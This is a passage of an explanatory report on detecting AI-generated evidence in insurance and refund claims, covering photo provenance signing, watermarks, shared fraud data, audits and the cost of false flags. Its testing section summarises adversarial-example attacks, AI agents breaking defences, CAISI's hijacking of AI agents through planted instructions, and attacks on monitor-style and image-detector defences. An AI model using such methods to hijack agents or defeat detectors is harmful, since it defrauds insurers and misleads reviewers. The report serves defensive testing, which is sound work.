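Contradictions are more useful. If a claimant says a dent happened yesterday but the file is dated before the policy began, the insurer should ask why, although the phone's clock may have been wrong. Checking for contradictions catches people who fake evidence carelessly, as it helped to do in the *Mendones* case, and puts almost no burden on honest claimants.

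### How a device signs a photo

Unlike ordinary metadata, a signed provenance record lets an insurer check who wrote it and whether anyone changed it later. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members.

The standard relies on two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA (2025) explains how a device or program combines them:

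1. Before the driver takes any photos, a certificate authority that C2PA has approved issues a certificate, which links the public key to a particular camera or app. According to Google (2025), these authorities have an incentive to certify only genuine copies of apps from trusted developers, because fakes would undermine the whole system.
2. When she takes a photo, the app writes a set of statements about it, called assertions. Two are compulsory: what the app did to the picture, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the picture.
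3. The app ties the assertions together in a structure that C2PA calls a claim, which has nothing to do with an insurance claim, and signs it with the private key.
4. If the phone is online, an outside service adds a signed time-stamp. The app can also attach confirmation that nobody has revoked, or cancelled, the certificate.

To check the photo, the insurer's software works through the record in the order that C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out:

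1. It finds the latest record in the file and the signed claim within it.
2. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.
3. It checks the time-stamp and looks for any revocation of the certificate.
4. It checks the assertions, then the records of any earlier versions of the picture.
5. It computes the hash of the picture it received and compares it with the hash in the record.

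If the driver edits the photo to deepen the dent after the app has signed it, the hashes will no longer match. If her editing program supports the standard, it can add a new record that lists the edit and names the original photo as the source.

A dishonest submitter can also delete a photo's signed provenance record, leaving an ordinary unsigned photo. Honest people lose records too, because many platforms strip or damage them when resizing pictures. As a partial remedy, C2PA describes storing a copy of the record online and finding it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's content. Fingerprints also match pictures that are only similar, so C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches.

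### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a device recorded a scene, not that the scene supports the claim. C2PA records establish that the information is intact and comes from a trusted signer, but not whether it is true. Photos of a door damaged with a hammer, a neighbour's car or a three-year-old dent would all have valid records.

In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers turn the data into a finished picture under Apple's own signature. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA records begin only after capture, so a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits can go unnoticed. Apple's method may close that gap, but developers quickly objected that a real sensor can photograph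 a screen, so a photo of a sharp screen showing a generated dent could still be signed.

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, had spent more than a decade asking for cameras with a feature like Apple's "Reference Image". In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature but notes that some questions remain unanswered.

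A signed time could help an insurer more than a signed image. If the driver has a photo of her intact door from Monday and one of the dent from Thursday, the damage happened in between. But a C2PA time-stamp shows only that a photo existed by a certain time, so Monday's photo could be an old picture of the door. Apple says its mode certifies that the phone captured the image in a specific period, which would rule that out.

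### When a camera signed a fake

The guarantee also depends on the device working properly. The Z6III was the first Nikon camera to support the company's signing service. In September 2025 a user, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

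Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far. The pause only stopped new users from installing certificates, and cameras that already had one could keep signing. heise online's *Photo news* adds that other websites for checking records still accepted the fakes.

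Revocation protects an insurer only if its software checks for it. Under the standard, an app can attach proof of a certificate's status when it signs, and according to C2PA's security guidance, software can keep validating a record after the certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it. Otherwise, the records of genuine photos would stop validating whenever a certificate expired. But the same rule can let a fake pass if a camera signed it before anyone discovered the camera's flaw. The standard allows an authority to revoke only the signatures from a certain period, but an insurer would be wise to also keep its own list of devices with known faults.

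### Who can send a signed photo?

Few phones sign photos by default. Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in 2025, were the first to attach a C2PA record to every photo from their own camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). The app also earned the highest security rating that C2PA then awarded. A year later, Apple introduced signing as an opt-in mode on an expensive new phone. Nobody appears to have published the share of insurance photos that arrive with a valid record, but it must be small while most people own other or older devices.

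This limits what an insurer can infer from a missing record. Suppose 5% of claims are false and no cheat can obtain a valid record. If 10% of honest claimants send one, 5.5% of the claims without a record are false, so the insurer learns almost nothing from a missing record. If 95% of honest claimants send one, 51% of the claims without a record are false. As with the bicycle receipts, missing evidence is informative only when nearly every honest person has it.

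The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that a missing record can already count against content. In an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*, Google says it wants to classify media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than as "AI" or "not AI". This suggests a better way to interpret a missing record, which is to treat an unsigned photo of a dent as unproven rather than suspicious.

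### Watermarks in generated pictures

An assessor can use a signed record to authenticate a genuine photo and a generator's watermark to identify an artificial one. Google's SynthID watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to the pixels as it makes the picture. People can't see the pattern, but a matching detector can find it even if the file has lost its metadata.

Watermark detection could catch fakes that are otherwise very hard to recognise, such as those from Google's image generator Gemini-3-Pro-Image. But a cheat can use a generator that adds no watermark, or process the picture until the detector can no longer read the watermark. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a photo is genuine.

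Finding one is stronger evidence, but it shows only that an AI tool produced or changed at least part of the picture. Sharpening a blurry photo with such a tool could leave one, so the insurer should ask for the original before accusing anyone.

### Searching for pictures and damage seen before

An insurer can compare every new photo with those from past claims and from the internet. Hashes find exact copies, and fingerprints also find copies that somebody has resized, compressed or slightly edited. This kind of search could have found the internet photos of damaged luggage and the picture in which an Admiral claimant had changed only the number plate. It will miss a newly generated picture because there is no earlier copy to match.

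It will also miss a new photo of an old dent. Li, Shen and Dong (2018) tried to solve this in *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* by searching past claims for the same damage. One neural network located the scratch or dent in a photo. Another turned the damaged area and the whole car into lists of numbers, and the system ranked past claims by how closely their numbers matched those of the new claim.

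The researchers photographed 92 cars with minor damage in car parks, four or five times each. They treated one photo of each car as a new claim and the others as the insurer's files. At best, the system ranked a photo of the right car first in 56.5% of searches, or 52 of the 92. With only the view of the whole car, it did so in 19.6%. Adding colour information to the combined system made it worse, perhaps because many of the cars were similar colours.

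This was a promising result on a hard problem in 2018, but the test was much easier than an insurer's task. Every search had a correct answer among 92 cars, whereas an insurer may have millions of past claims, and most new damage will match none of them. The study doesn't report how often the system would wrongly link an honest claim to an old one. Image models have improved greatly since, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a large insurer's files.

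### Sharing claims between companies

A company that searches only its own files can't find a photo that was sent to its competitors. Somebody sent the same picture to four Chinese shops. If a cheat did this to four insurers, a search of their combined files would find a match for every claim after the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a fraud database shared across shopping platforms and designed to protect buyers' privacy.

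Insurers are further along in sharing intelligence. Ursula Jallow, director of Britain's Insurance Fraud Bureau, describes its expanding partnerships and intelligence sharing in *IFB on connecting dots to disrupt insurance fraud* (November 2026). Verisk has built a separate platform where British insurers and investigators exchange intelligence. In September 2026, it also announced a product that combines such intelligence with an analysis of links between claims and forensic checks on images (Verisk, 2026).

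*ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection* (Insurance Council of Australia, 2025) announces a national platform that would alert investigators to suspicious activity in real time and let insurers investigate organised fraud together. It starts with car insurance. The council's 49 members represent about 85% of Australia's general insurance industry, but the platform will cover only those that take part. Participating insurers are to share data using encryption, restricted access and other privacy protections.

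The council expected the building work to begin in early 2026 and said similar schemes in Britain, France, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore were using the same supplier's software. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported on the shared effort and on insurers' admission that their defences had not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork. There appear to be no public figures on how many false claims the Australian platform has stopped or how many honest claims it has flagged.

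Sharing works best against people who reuse something, such as a photo, a phone number or a damaged car. A driver who exaggerates a dent only once leaves nothing for other insurers to recognise. Sharing can also spread one insurer's mistaken suspicion of an honest customer to all the others.

### Codes on products

A shop often can't tell whether the cracked cup in a refund photo is the one it sold. Zhang and colleagues suggest building a verifiable code into the product. The buyer would have to include the code in the photo, so a picture of somebody else's cup would fail, and the shop could refuse a second refund for the same code.

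But a dishonest buyer usually has the real product, and can copy its code into an edited picture or photograph the code and add a crack beside it. A code works better with a live request, such as asking the buyer to film the code and the crack in one continuous shot. The code doesn't show who broke the cup, and is hard to attach to a durian. If a code cost 0.1 yuan per item, it would take a tenth of the fruit seller's one-yuan profit on every order, including those that never lead to a complaint.

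### Records the claimant doesn't control

With each of these measures, the claimant still controls the scene. A record from someone else can establish facts that no photo shows. For example, a tracking device fitted by the insurer might register a knock at 2.15 pm while the car was parked. That would support the driver's account of when it happened, but it would not identify the other car. The crash recorders built into many cars are less useful here because they typically save data only after a harder impact.

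A repair invoice shows what a garage charged for, but it comes too late to help with the first estimate, and there won't be one if the driver takes a cash payment and doesn't have the dent repaired.

How the record reaches the insurer matters as much as who wrote it. In the earlier example, cheats could generate a photo, a police report and an invoice together, and one false claim in five had all three. Suppose the insurer gets the invoice directly from the garage, and only a fifth of the cheats who had all three can arrange that, for instance through an accomplice. Then only one false claim in 25 has all three. If the insurer accepts a copy of the invoice from the claimant, the figure goes back to one in five.

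People can still defeat independent records by staging a real event. A driver who deliberately backs into a post creates a genuine impact, dent and invoice. However, she has to damage her own car to do this, which is much more expensive than changing a prompt.

### Which measures do most for the least trouble?

The table ranks the measures by how much harder they probably make faking, relative to the burden they put on honest claimants. The order is a judgement based on the easiest way around each measure.

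| Rank | Measure | Cheapest way around it | Burden on an honest claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records sent directly by a third party | Find an accomplice or stage a real event | Giving permission, if a record exists |
| 2 | Shared searches for reused images and damage | Make a new picture | None, unless the search finds a false match |
| 3 | Metadata and watermark checks | Edit the metadata or change generator | Almost none |
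| 4 | Capture inside the insurer's app | Photograph a screen or stage the scene | A few minutes and a suitable phone |
| 5 | Unpredictable requests for video | Stage the scene or generate a consistent video | More time, and the item must still exist |
| 6 | Codes on products | Copy the code into an edited picture | Little effort, but possibly higher prices |
| 7 | Compulsory signed records | Photograph a screen or stage the scene | Buying a new phone, for most people |

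Metadata and watermark checks rank third only because they cost almost nothing to run. A careful cheat can avoid both in minutes. App capture and video requests are stronger but take up honest people's time, so an insurer might reserve video requests for suspicious claims and a random sample of the rest.

Signed records rank last because few claimants can supply them today, and they would move up as more phones sign photos by default. Until then, an insurer could make signing optional. This spares claimants who can't sign, but it also lets a cheat send an unsigned photo, so optional signing deters cheating only if the insurer audits unsigned claims more often.

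The evidence for this ranking is thin. Björkegren and colleagues measured what it cost people in Nairobi to change their phone habits, but nobody appears to have measured the cost of getting around any of the methods ranked here. The Indian crop trial used guided photos for every farmer, so it can't show whether guided photos prevent more cheating than ordinary uploads. The order of fourth and fifth place is especially uncertain because it depends on how often current video generators can satisfy an unexpected request, which no published test seems to have measured.

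## How should an AI assessor be tested against claimants who adapt?

An insurer can find out how hard its checks are to get around by paying people to try. Most developers use a cheaper test, in which they collect genuine and fake evidence, set some aside, and report how much of that portion the assessor classifies correctly. A fixed test set like this is useful for comparing two versions of a program, but the people who made the fakes had never seen the assessor, so the test doesn't measure how well the assessor handles claimants who adapt.

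In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from research on image classifiers.

### Defences that passed their own tests

To build an adversarial example, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. She then repeats one step hundreds of times:

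next image = current image + step size × direction that increases the error fastest

After each step she pulls the image back within the largest change that the test allows.

Many early defences made the gradient useless, so this search failed even though pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. Some defences cleaned up the picture in a way that left no usable gradient, and others altered it at random before classifying it.

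In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences presented at a leading conference as able to withstand an attacker who knew everything about them. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues got around six of these completely and one partially. If a defence cleaned up the picture, they calculated the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, which was accurate enough because the cleaned picture was almost the same. If a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions. Four of the seven defences, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on images altered by the attack.

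The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defences with attacks designed to beat them. By 2020 nearly all of them reported such adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked 13 recent defences and got around all of them. Many researchers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten someone else's, without adapting it to their own. The 13 were not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so one shared flaw can't explain the result.

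Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, so whoever proposes the defence has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite test can show that. An insurer can learn from testing only that particular testers, with particular knowledge and a particular budget, failed to deceive the assessor.

### What newer work adds

AI agents can now automate at least some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this could not be done because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of a set of tidy versions written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that beat more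 than 30 existing methods, though without any fundamentally new idea, and argued that every new defence should have to withstand at least this kind of attack. An insurer can therefore leave part of an adaptive test to an agent, but a fraud ring with a copy of the model can also use an agent to find attacks.

People have still found attacks that programs missed. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared the two on the same selection of defended systems. Their search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

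Image detectors have the same weakness. One family of detectors compresses a picture, rebuilds it and measures how much it has changed, because generated pictures tend to change less than photos do. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) invisibly altered fakes so that they changed more when rebuilt, and the detectors classified them as photos. Fakes altered to fool one detector also fooled others of the same kind. A dishonest claimant could therefore practise on a free detector without seeing the insurer's.

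Testing an AI against a fixed set of attacks can understate its vulnerability to attackers who adapt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an AI agent, running on a 2024 model, by planting instructions in the data it read. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack built for that model succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI developed its attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the result was not limited to the tasks used for development.

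None of these attackers was seeking an insurance payment, and most knew far more about their target than a typical claimant would, so their success rates won't carry over to claims. Many cheats also never adapt, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones* with their looping video. An insurer should therefore keep its fixed test to estimate how well it performs against people who don't know the assessor, and use the adaptive test to estimate how badly it could perform once some of them do.

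### What the claimant knows, can spend and can try

Before testing, the insurer should write down what it assumes about the attacker, starting with what the attacker knows. One tester might have only the instructions every customer gets. Another might have last year's rules, since people often respond to past rules, as in the model by Shao and colleagues. A third should know everything, because rules leak.

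Comparing these testers shows how much protection secrecy gives. In one case it helped, but not enough to rely on. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence that runs a language model a second time on a dummy task and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. An attack that ignored the second run succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one designed with full knowledge of it.

The budget is easy to set too low when claims are small. Nobody would spend 5,000 yuan developing a trick to get one refund of 20 yuan. But somebody who can reuse the trick will compare the development cost with the profit from all the refunds together:

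number of refunds × (refund − cost of each fake) > development cost

If each fake costs one yuan, the trick pays for itself after 264 refunds. The test budget should therefore depend on how many times a claimant or a group sharing accounts could repeat a trick before the platform noticed.

Testers also need to be free to invent, alter, stage and withhold evidence, hide text in documents, and argue with whoever reviews the claim. If they can only edit photos, the insurer is testing only its detector for edited photos, not the whole assessor.

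Athalye and colleagues suggest a way to check the test itself. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always fool the classifier, so if the attack fails, something is wrong with it. Similarly, a tester who may stage a real collision with a real second car should be able to get a claim paid. If he can't, either he isn't trying hard enough or the assessor refuses almost everyone.

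### Running the test

Some of the fakes should come from image generators that the developers did not use in training. In the test by Yu and colleagues, all ten dedicated image detectors scored lower on images found in circulation than their average across eight older collections. They were also worse at ranking fakes above genuine photos, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

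A collection of new fakes soon goes out of date. Yu and colleagues update theirs with scheduled searches of news and fact-checking sites, and people then verify the evidence for each image. They don't use a detector to choose the images. An insurer that chose test images with its own detector would fill the test with fakes the detector already recognises.

Testers should earn money when a false claim succeeds, ideally in proportion to what the insurer would have paid. A tester on a flat daily fee has little reason to continue after the first few attempts fail. The insurer should pay the full reward only for the first use of each method, or testers will keep resubmitting the same successful trick. A contest can attract a lot of effort. According to CAISI, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents in a contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI also values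 such contests because the attacks they produce can improve later tests.

Each trick should be tried more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt on every task had had an independent 57% chance, so hijacking evidently worked far less often on some tasks than on others. An insurer therefore can't calculate the effect of repetition from a single-attempt average and has to measure it. It should also record how many attempts were made before anyone noticed, since a refund customer with many accounts may get 25 attempts but a driver with one car probably won't.

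### What to measure

Accuracy can point to the wrong assessor. In this invented test, three versions each judge 100 false claims and 1,000 honest ones.

| Version | False claims paid | Average payment | Money lost | Honest claims refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 20 | 97.3% |
| B | 30 | $200 | $6,000 | 20 | 95.5% |
| C | 10 | $200 | $2,000 | 60 | 93.6% |

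Version A is the most accurate and loses by far the most money. Version C loses $4,000 less than B but refuses 40 more honest claims, so it is better only if each wrong refusal costs less than $100. That limit is too high if false claims are more common in the test than in practice. If only 5% of claims in practice are false, the saving is about half as large and the limit falls to about $53.

Averages across types of fraud are also misleading. Say an assessor pays 5% of false claims in each of nine types and 60% in a tenth, claims with edited photos of water damage. The average is 10.5% if all ten types are equally common, but it will move towards 60% as cheats discover which type works best. The insurer should therefore report the result for the worst type as well as the average.

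The test should cover every step from submission to payment. If software flags 80% of false claims but a hurried reviewer clears half of the flagged ones, the insurer still pays 60% of all false claims. The reviewers must not know which claims are tests, because people look harder when they expect fakes.

The insurer has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the rules or the review process, or when a much better image generator appears. Rerunning old attacks shows only whether an old weakness has come back. The model in CAISI's test resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, but that is little evidence of how well it would resist new attacks designed for it.

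### How missing labels hide mistakes

An insurer's past claims are an unreliable test of an AI assessor because the files record what the insurer decided, which may not match what happened. If 500 of 10,000 claims were false, for example, the files would show any of those 500 that the insurer approved as valid.

| Source of the photo | False claims | Caught | Recorded as honest |
|---|---|---|---|
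| Internet | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Image generator | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| **Total** | **500** | **250** | **250** |

A model that trains on these files will learn that 95% of the claims with generated photos were honest, when none were. If it reproduces their decisions exactly, it will score 100% on a test taken from the files but pay half of all false claims. A better model that also flags the other 190 generated photos will seem to make 190 false accusations, so the insurer could easily reject it.

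Retraining makes this worse if the insurer investigates only the claims its current model flags. New fraud labels then mostly cover the kinds of fraud the model can already find, and other fraudulent claims stay in the files labelled as honest. Honest claims can be mislabelled too, because a claimant who gives up after a refusal may remain in the files as a fraudster.

Randomly chosen audits can correct this, because a claim's chance of selection doesn't depend on how the model assessed it. If the insurer fully checks 2% of the 9,750 claims recorded as honest, it will do 195 audits and can expect to find about five false claims, four of them with generated photos. Each represents 50 claims, so the insurer would estimate that it missed 250. By chance, the audits could easily find as few as two false claims or as many as nine, so the estimate could range from 100 to 450.

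Four examples are too few to train a model on, but they show that generated photos are getting through. The insurer can search its files for similar claims and train on what it finds. It must leave those extra cases out of its estimate because it didn't choose them at random.

### What 300 clean audits prove

An insurer that fully checks 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and finds no false ones has not shown that there are none. If the true share is p, the chance that all 300 turn out honest is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

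(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean audits gives an approximate upper bound on the share of accepted claims that are false. For an insurer that accepts 100,000 claims a year, 300 clean audits give a bound of 1%, so they don't rule out just under 1,000 false payments a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits, which at $150 each would cost $450,000 instead of $45,000. If three of the 300 audits had found false claims, the best estimate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%.

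These figures assume that an audit always reveals the truth. If audits expose only 80% of false claims, the bound after 300 clean audits rises to about 1.2%. An inspector may have almost no chance of recognising that a claimant made a dent with a hammer, so audits give hardly any bound for such claims.

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), now has an independent contractor review a random sample of about 37,500 claims per reporting period. An earlier sample of about 6,000 was large enough for a national figure but not for separate figures for each type of service.

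Separate figures matter because error rates can differ widely between categories. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* estimates in its 2025 figures that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper. The rate was 3.15% for the main category of hospital inpatient care and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies.

CMS stresses that its improper payment rate does not measure fraud. A payment counts as improper if it broke Medicare's rules or if the provider failed to send the records, and either can happen without deception. A provider who invents a treatment and forges consistent records for it might also pass the review. But counting missing records as failures is sensible, because dishonest providers could otherwise drop out of the sample by not replying.

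### Planted claims

Planted test claims can cover some of what audits miss. The insurer or a contractor uses the ordinary channels to submit claims it knows are false. For example, it can dent a scrapped car's door with a hammer, blame another driver and see whether the claim is challenged. Nobody has to investigate the claim afterwards, because the tester already knows it is false.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tests public programmes by submitting fictitious applications. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes such a test of subsidised health insurance. The federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants that GAO submitted in October 2024, at a cost of about $2,350 a month in subsidies. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had cover in September 2025.

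The marketplace asked some of the four applicants for proof of identity, citizenship or income. GAO sent no documents, and the applicants got their cover anyway. A test of how well the marketplace recognised forged documents would not have revealed this, because the applicants didn't need any. GAO warns that its results are illustrative and don't apply to enrolled people in general. The results show that certain fake applications can succeed, but they don't measure how many real applicants submit them.

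An insurer can estimate how many false claims it receives by combining planted claims with its own records. If it catches 40 of 100 planted claims and has also caught 200 false claims of the same type from real claimants, it probably received about 500. With only 100 planted claims, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, which puts the total between 400 and 670. The estimate also assumes that the planted claims are about as convincing as the real cheats' claims. If the cheats' claims are more convincing, the true total is higher.

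The insurer should plant honest claims too, including some with dark photos and clumsy wording, to find out how often the AI assessor refuses them. The insurer also has to label every planted claim afterwards, or the false ones it paid will enter the training data as honest.

### Signs of adaptation after launch

Some responses to a rule show up in ordinary claims data. Suppose an insurer starts inspecting every claim of $1,000 or more. Before the change, it received 120 claims a month for $950–999 and 115 for $1,000–1,049. Afterwards, it receives 180 and 60. Claimants have almost certainly learned the threshold, though some may be honest people who left out a small item to avoid waiting for an inspector.

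Repeated submissions with small changes can come from somebody searching for a version that passes or from a customer whose first photo was blurred. A sudden rise in whatever the assessor rewards, such as wide shots with a visible number plate, is similarly ambiguous.

A fall in flagged claims is easy to misread. If an assessor flags 6% of claims in its first month and 3% six months later, it may have deterred cheats, or cheats may have learned to avoid detection. Inspectors in Chile faced the same ambiguity when open sales of illegal fish fell while some vendors were hiding the fish in coolers. Random audits of accepted claims can distinguish the two explanations, because the share of those claims that are false will rise only if cheats are getting through.

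Such audits can alert the insurer to a rise in false claims. With 300 audits a month and a usual false share of 1%, the insurer will find about three false claims in a typical month. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the share triples to 3%, it has about an 80% chance of noticing within a month. A smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, would take much longer to detect.

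Keeping the original evidence also helps. When a better detector becomes available, the insurer can run last year's accepted photos through it and audit a sample of any that are flagged. This may be the only way to find fakes that no program could recognise when they were submitted.

### Is this too expensive for small claims?

Spending $150 to inspect a $30 refund can be justified if the purpose is to measure the assessor, though not if it is to recover the $30. The precision of the measurement depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of claims, so the cost can be spread over many claims. If a check costs 10 yuan, 300 checks cost a shopping platform 3,000 yuan, which is 0.003 yuan per refund over a million refunds.

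The objection is much stronger for a small company. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year that audited 300 of them at $150 each would add $22.50 to the average cost per claim. It could instead audit 59, which would add about $4.40 per claim and put the upper bound at 5% if all were clean. The software supplier could also run the adaptive test once and share the cost among its customers. Each insurer would still need to plant some claims itself, because insurers' rules and reviewers differ.

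Some small claims soon become impossible to verify, whatever the budget. A platform can't inspect mouldy fruit that the buyer threw away last week. It would have to choose claims for checking as they arrive and send a courier to look that day, perhaps paying the buyer a small amount for the trouble.

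## What do the safeguards cost honest claimants?

Every safeguard against fraud places some burden on honest claimants, because the company can't tell in advance who is honest. A shopper may have to keep mouldy fruit until a courier comes to look at it, for example, which is a small inconvenience.

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are false. Its detector catches 90% of the false claims and flags 3% of the honest ones.

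| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | **4,740** | **95,260** | **100,000** |

The detector classifies 96.9% of the claims correctly, but 62% of the claims it flags are honest, because honest claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1.

### Refusing flagged claims or checking them

If each claim is for $1,000, an insurer that automatically refuses every flagged claim stops $1.8 million of fraud and withholds $2.94 million from people it owes. The two amounts will appear in its accounts as a single $4.74 million reduction in payments.

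It could instead inspect every flagged claim for $150. The table assumes, as in earlier examples, that inspections expose 80% of the false claims and wrongly label 2% of the honest ones as false.

| | Refuse every flagged claim | Inspect every flagged claim |
|---|---|---|
| False claims paid | 200 | 560 |
| Honest claims refused | 2,940 | 59 |
| Honest claims delayed by an inspection | 0 | 2,940 |
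| Cost of inspections | $0 | $711,000 |

Inspecting costs $711,000 and lets through another $360,000 of fraud, but 2,881 more honest claimants get their money. Together, those costs come to about $372 for each of them, which is good value for a $1,000 claim. The insurer itself would still save money by refusing them all.

A $150 inspection is not worth doing for a $30 refund. A shop that paid all the flagged requests would lose $54,000 to cheats and pay honest buyers the $88,200 it owed them. A cheaper check, such as asking for the original photo file, might work better than paying everyone or refusing everyone.

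Automatic refusal is easier to defend if the detector rarely flags honest claims. For 95% of flagged claims to be false, it would have to flag no more than about one honest claim in 1,000, rather than 30.

Small error rates also add up for people who claim often. If each honest refund request has a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a shopper who makes ten requests has a 26% chance of at least one flag. If the errors come from something lasting, such as an old phone with a poor camera, the same people will be flagged repeatedly.

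### The case for strictness

Honest customers also pay for fraud, which gives insurers a serious argument for accepting some of these errors. Insurance Business' *Can you spot the fake?* cites an estimate from Britain's Insurance Fraud Register that fraud adds £50 to the average annual premium. The article publicises research by SAS, which sells anti-fraud software, so the figure deserves some caution.

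The 2% share of false claims isn't fixed. If cheats learned that an insurer had stopped checking and false claims rose to 10%, the same detector would flag 9,000 false claims and 2,700 honest ones, so only 23% of the flagged claims would be honest. Strict checking therefore also deters false claims, a benefit that counts of detected fraud don't include. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* reports a 39% rise in the value of the motor fraud that Aviva detected, although better detection could account for some of that.

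However, the savings are spread across all customers, while each mistake causes the kind of large individual loss that people buy insurance to avoid. If the 100,000 claims came from a million customers, refusing the 1,800 false ones would save each customer $1.80, but 2,940 honest claimants would lose $1,000 each.

A wrong accusation can also harm an honest claimant beyond the loss of the claim. Debevoise notes that American states often require insurers to report fraud to the authorities, so an insurer could mistakenly report an honest customer. An insurer that wrongly refuses a whole claim may itself face a lawsuit for acting in bad faith, attention from regulators and damage to its reputation.

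### Genuine evidence that people doubt

Untrained people can be far more suspicious than the detector in this example. Participants in the SLED-1400 test, who judged real and generated evidence photos, rejected 51.3% of the real receipts. That figure comes from 119 judgements, so the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 60%.

Their suspicion helped them catch 71% of the fake receipts, compared with 65% of fakes across all categories. Tan and colleagues found that people generally missed fewer fakes in the categories where they rejected more genuine photos. But if 2% of a company's receipts were fake and a clerk judged them as these participants did, 97% of the receipts she rejected would be genuine. A real clerk would probably be less suspicious than the participants, who knew to expect fakes.

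Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a British firm that examines claims for insurers, worries that genuine claim footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). One investigator's concern doesn't establish how common the problem is.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine evidence helps anyone the evidence would harm. Suppose the driver with the dented door has dashcam footage of a van reversing into it. The van's driver can accuse her of generating it with AI. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit he gets the liar's dividend. A merchant who doesn't want to give a refund could make the same accusation against a customer with genuine evidence.

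In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the dividend for a genuine recording without a signed provenance record is the probability that an observer should give to the recording being inauthentic. In the earlier example of signed photos, the dividend on an honest person's unsigned photo would be 5.5% if 10% of honest claimants signed theirs, and 51% if 95% did. Widespread signing therefore protects the people who can sign and makes everyone else's photos easier to deny.

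The experimental evidence comes from politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's embarrassing remarks, followed by a made-up response from the politician. When the report was in writing, a false claim that it was misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two main experiments, compared with no response. In the first of these, the share of participants opposing the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%.

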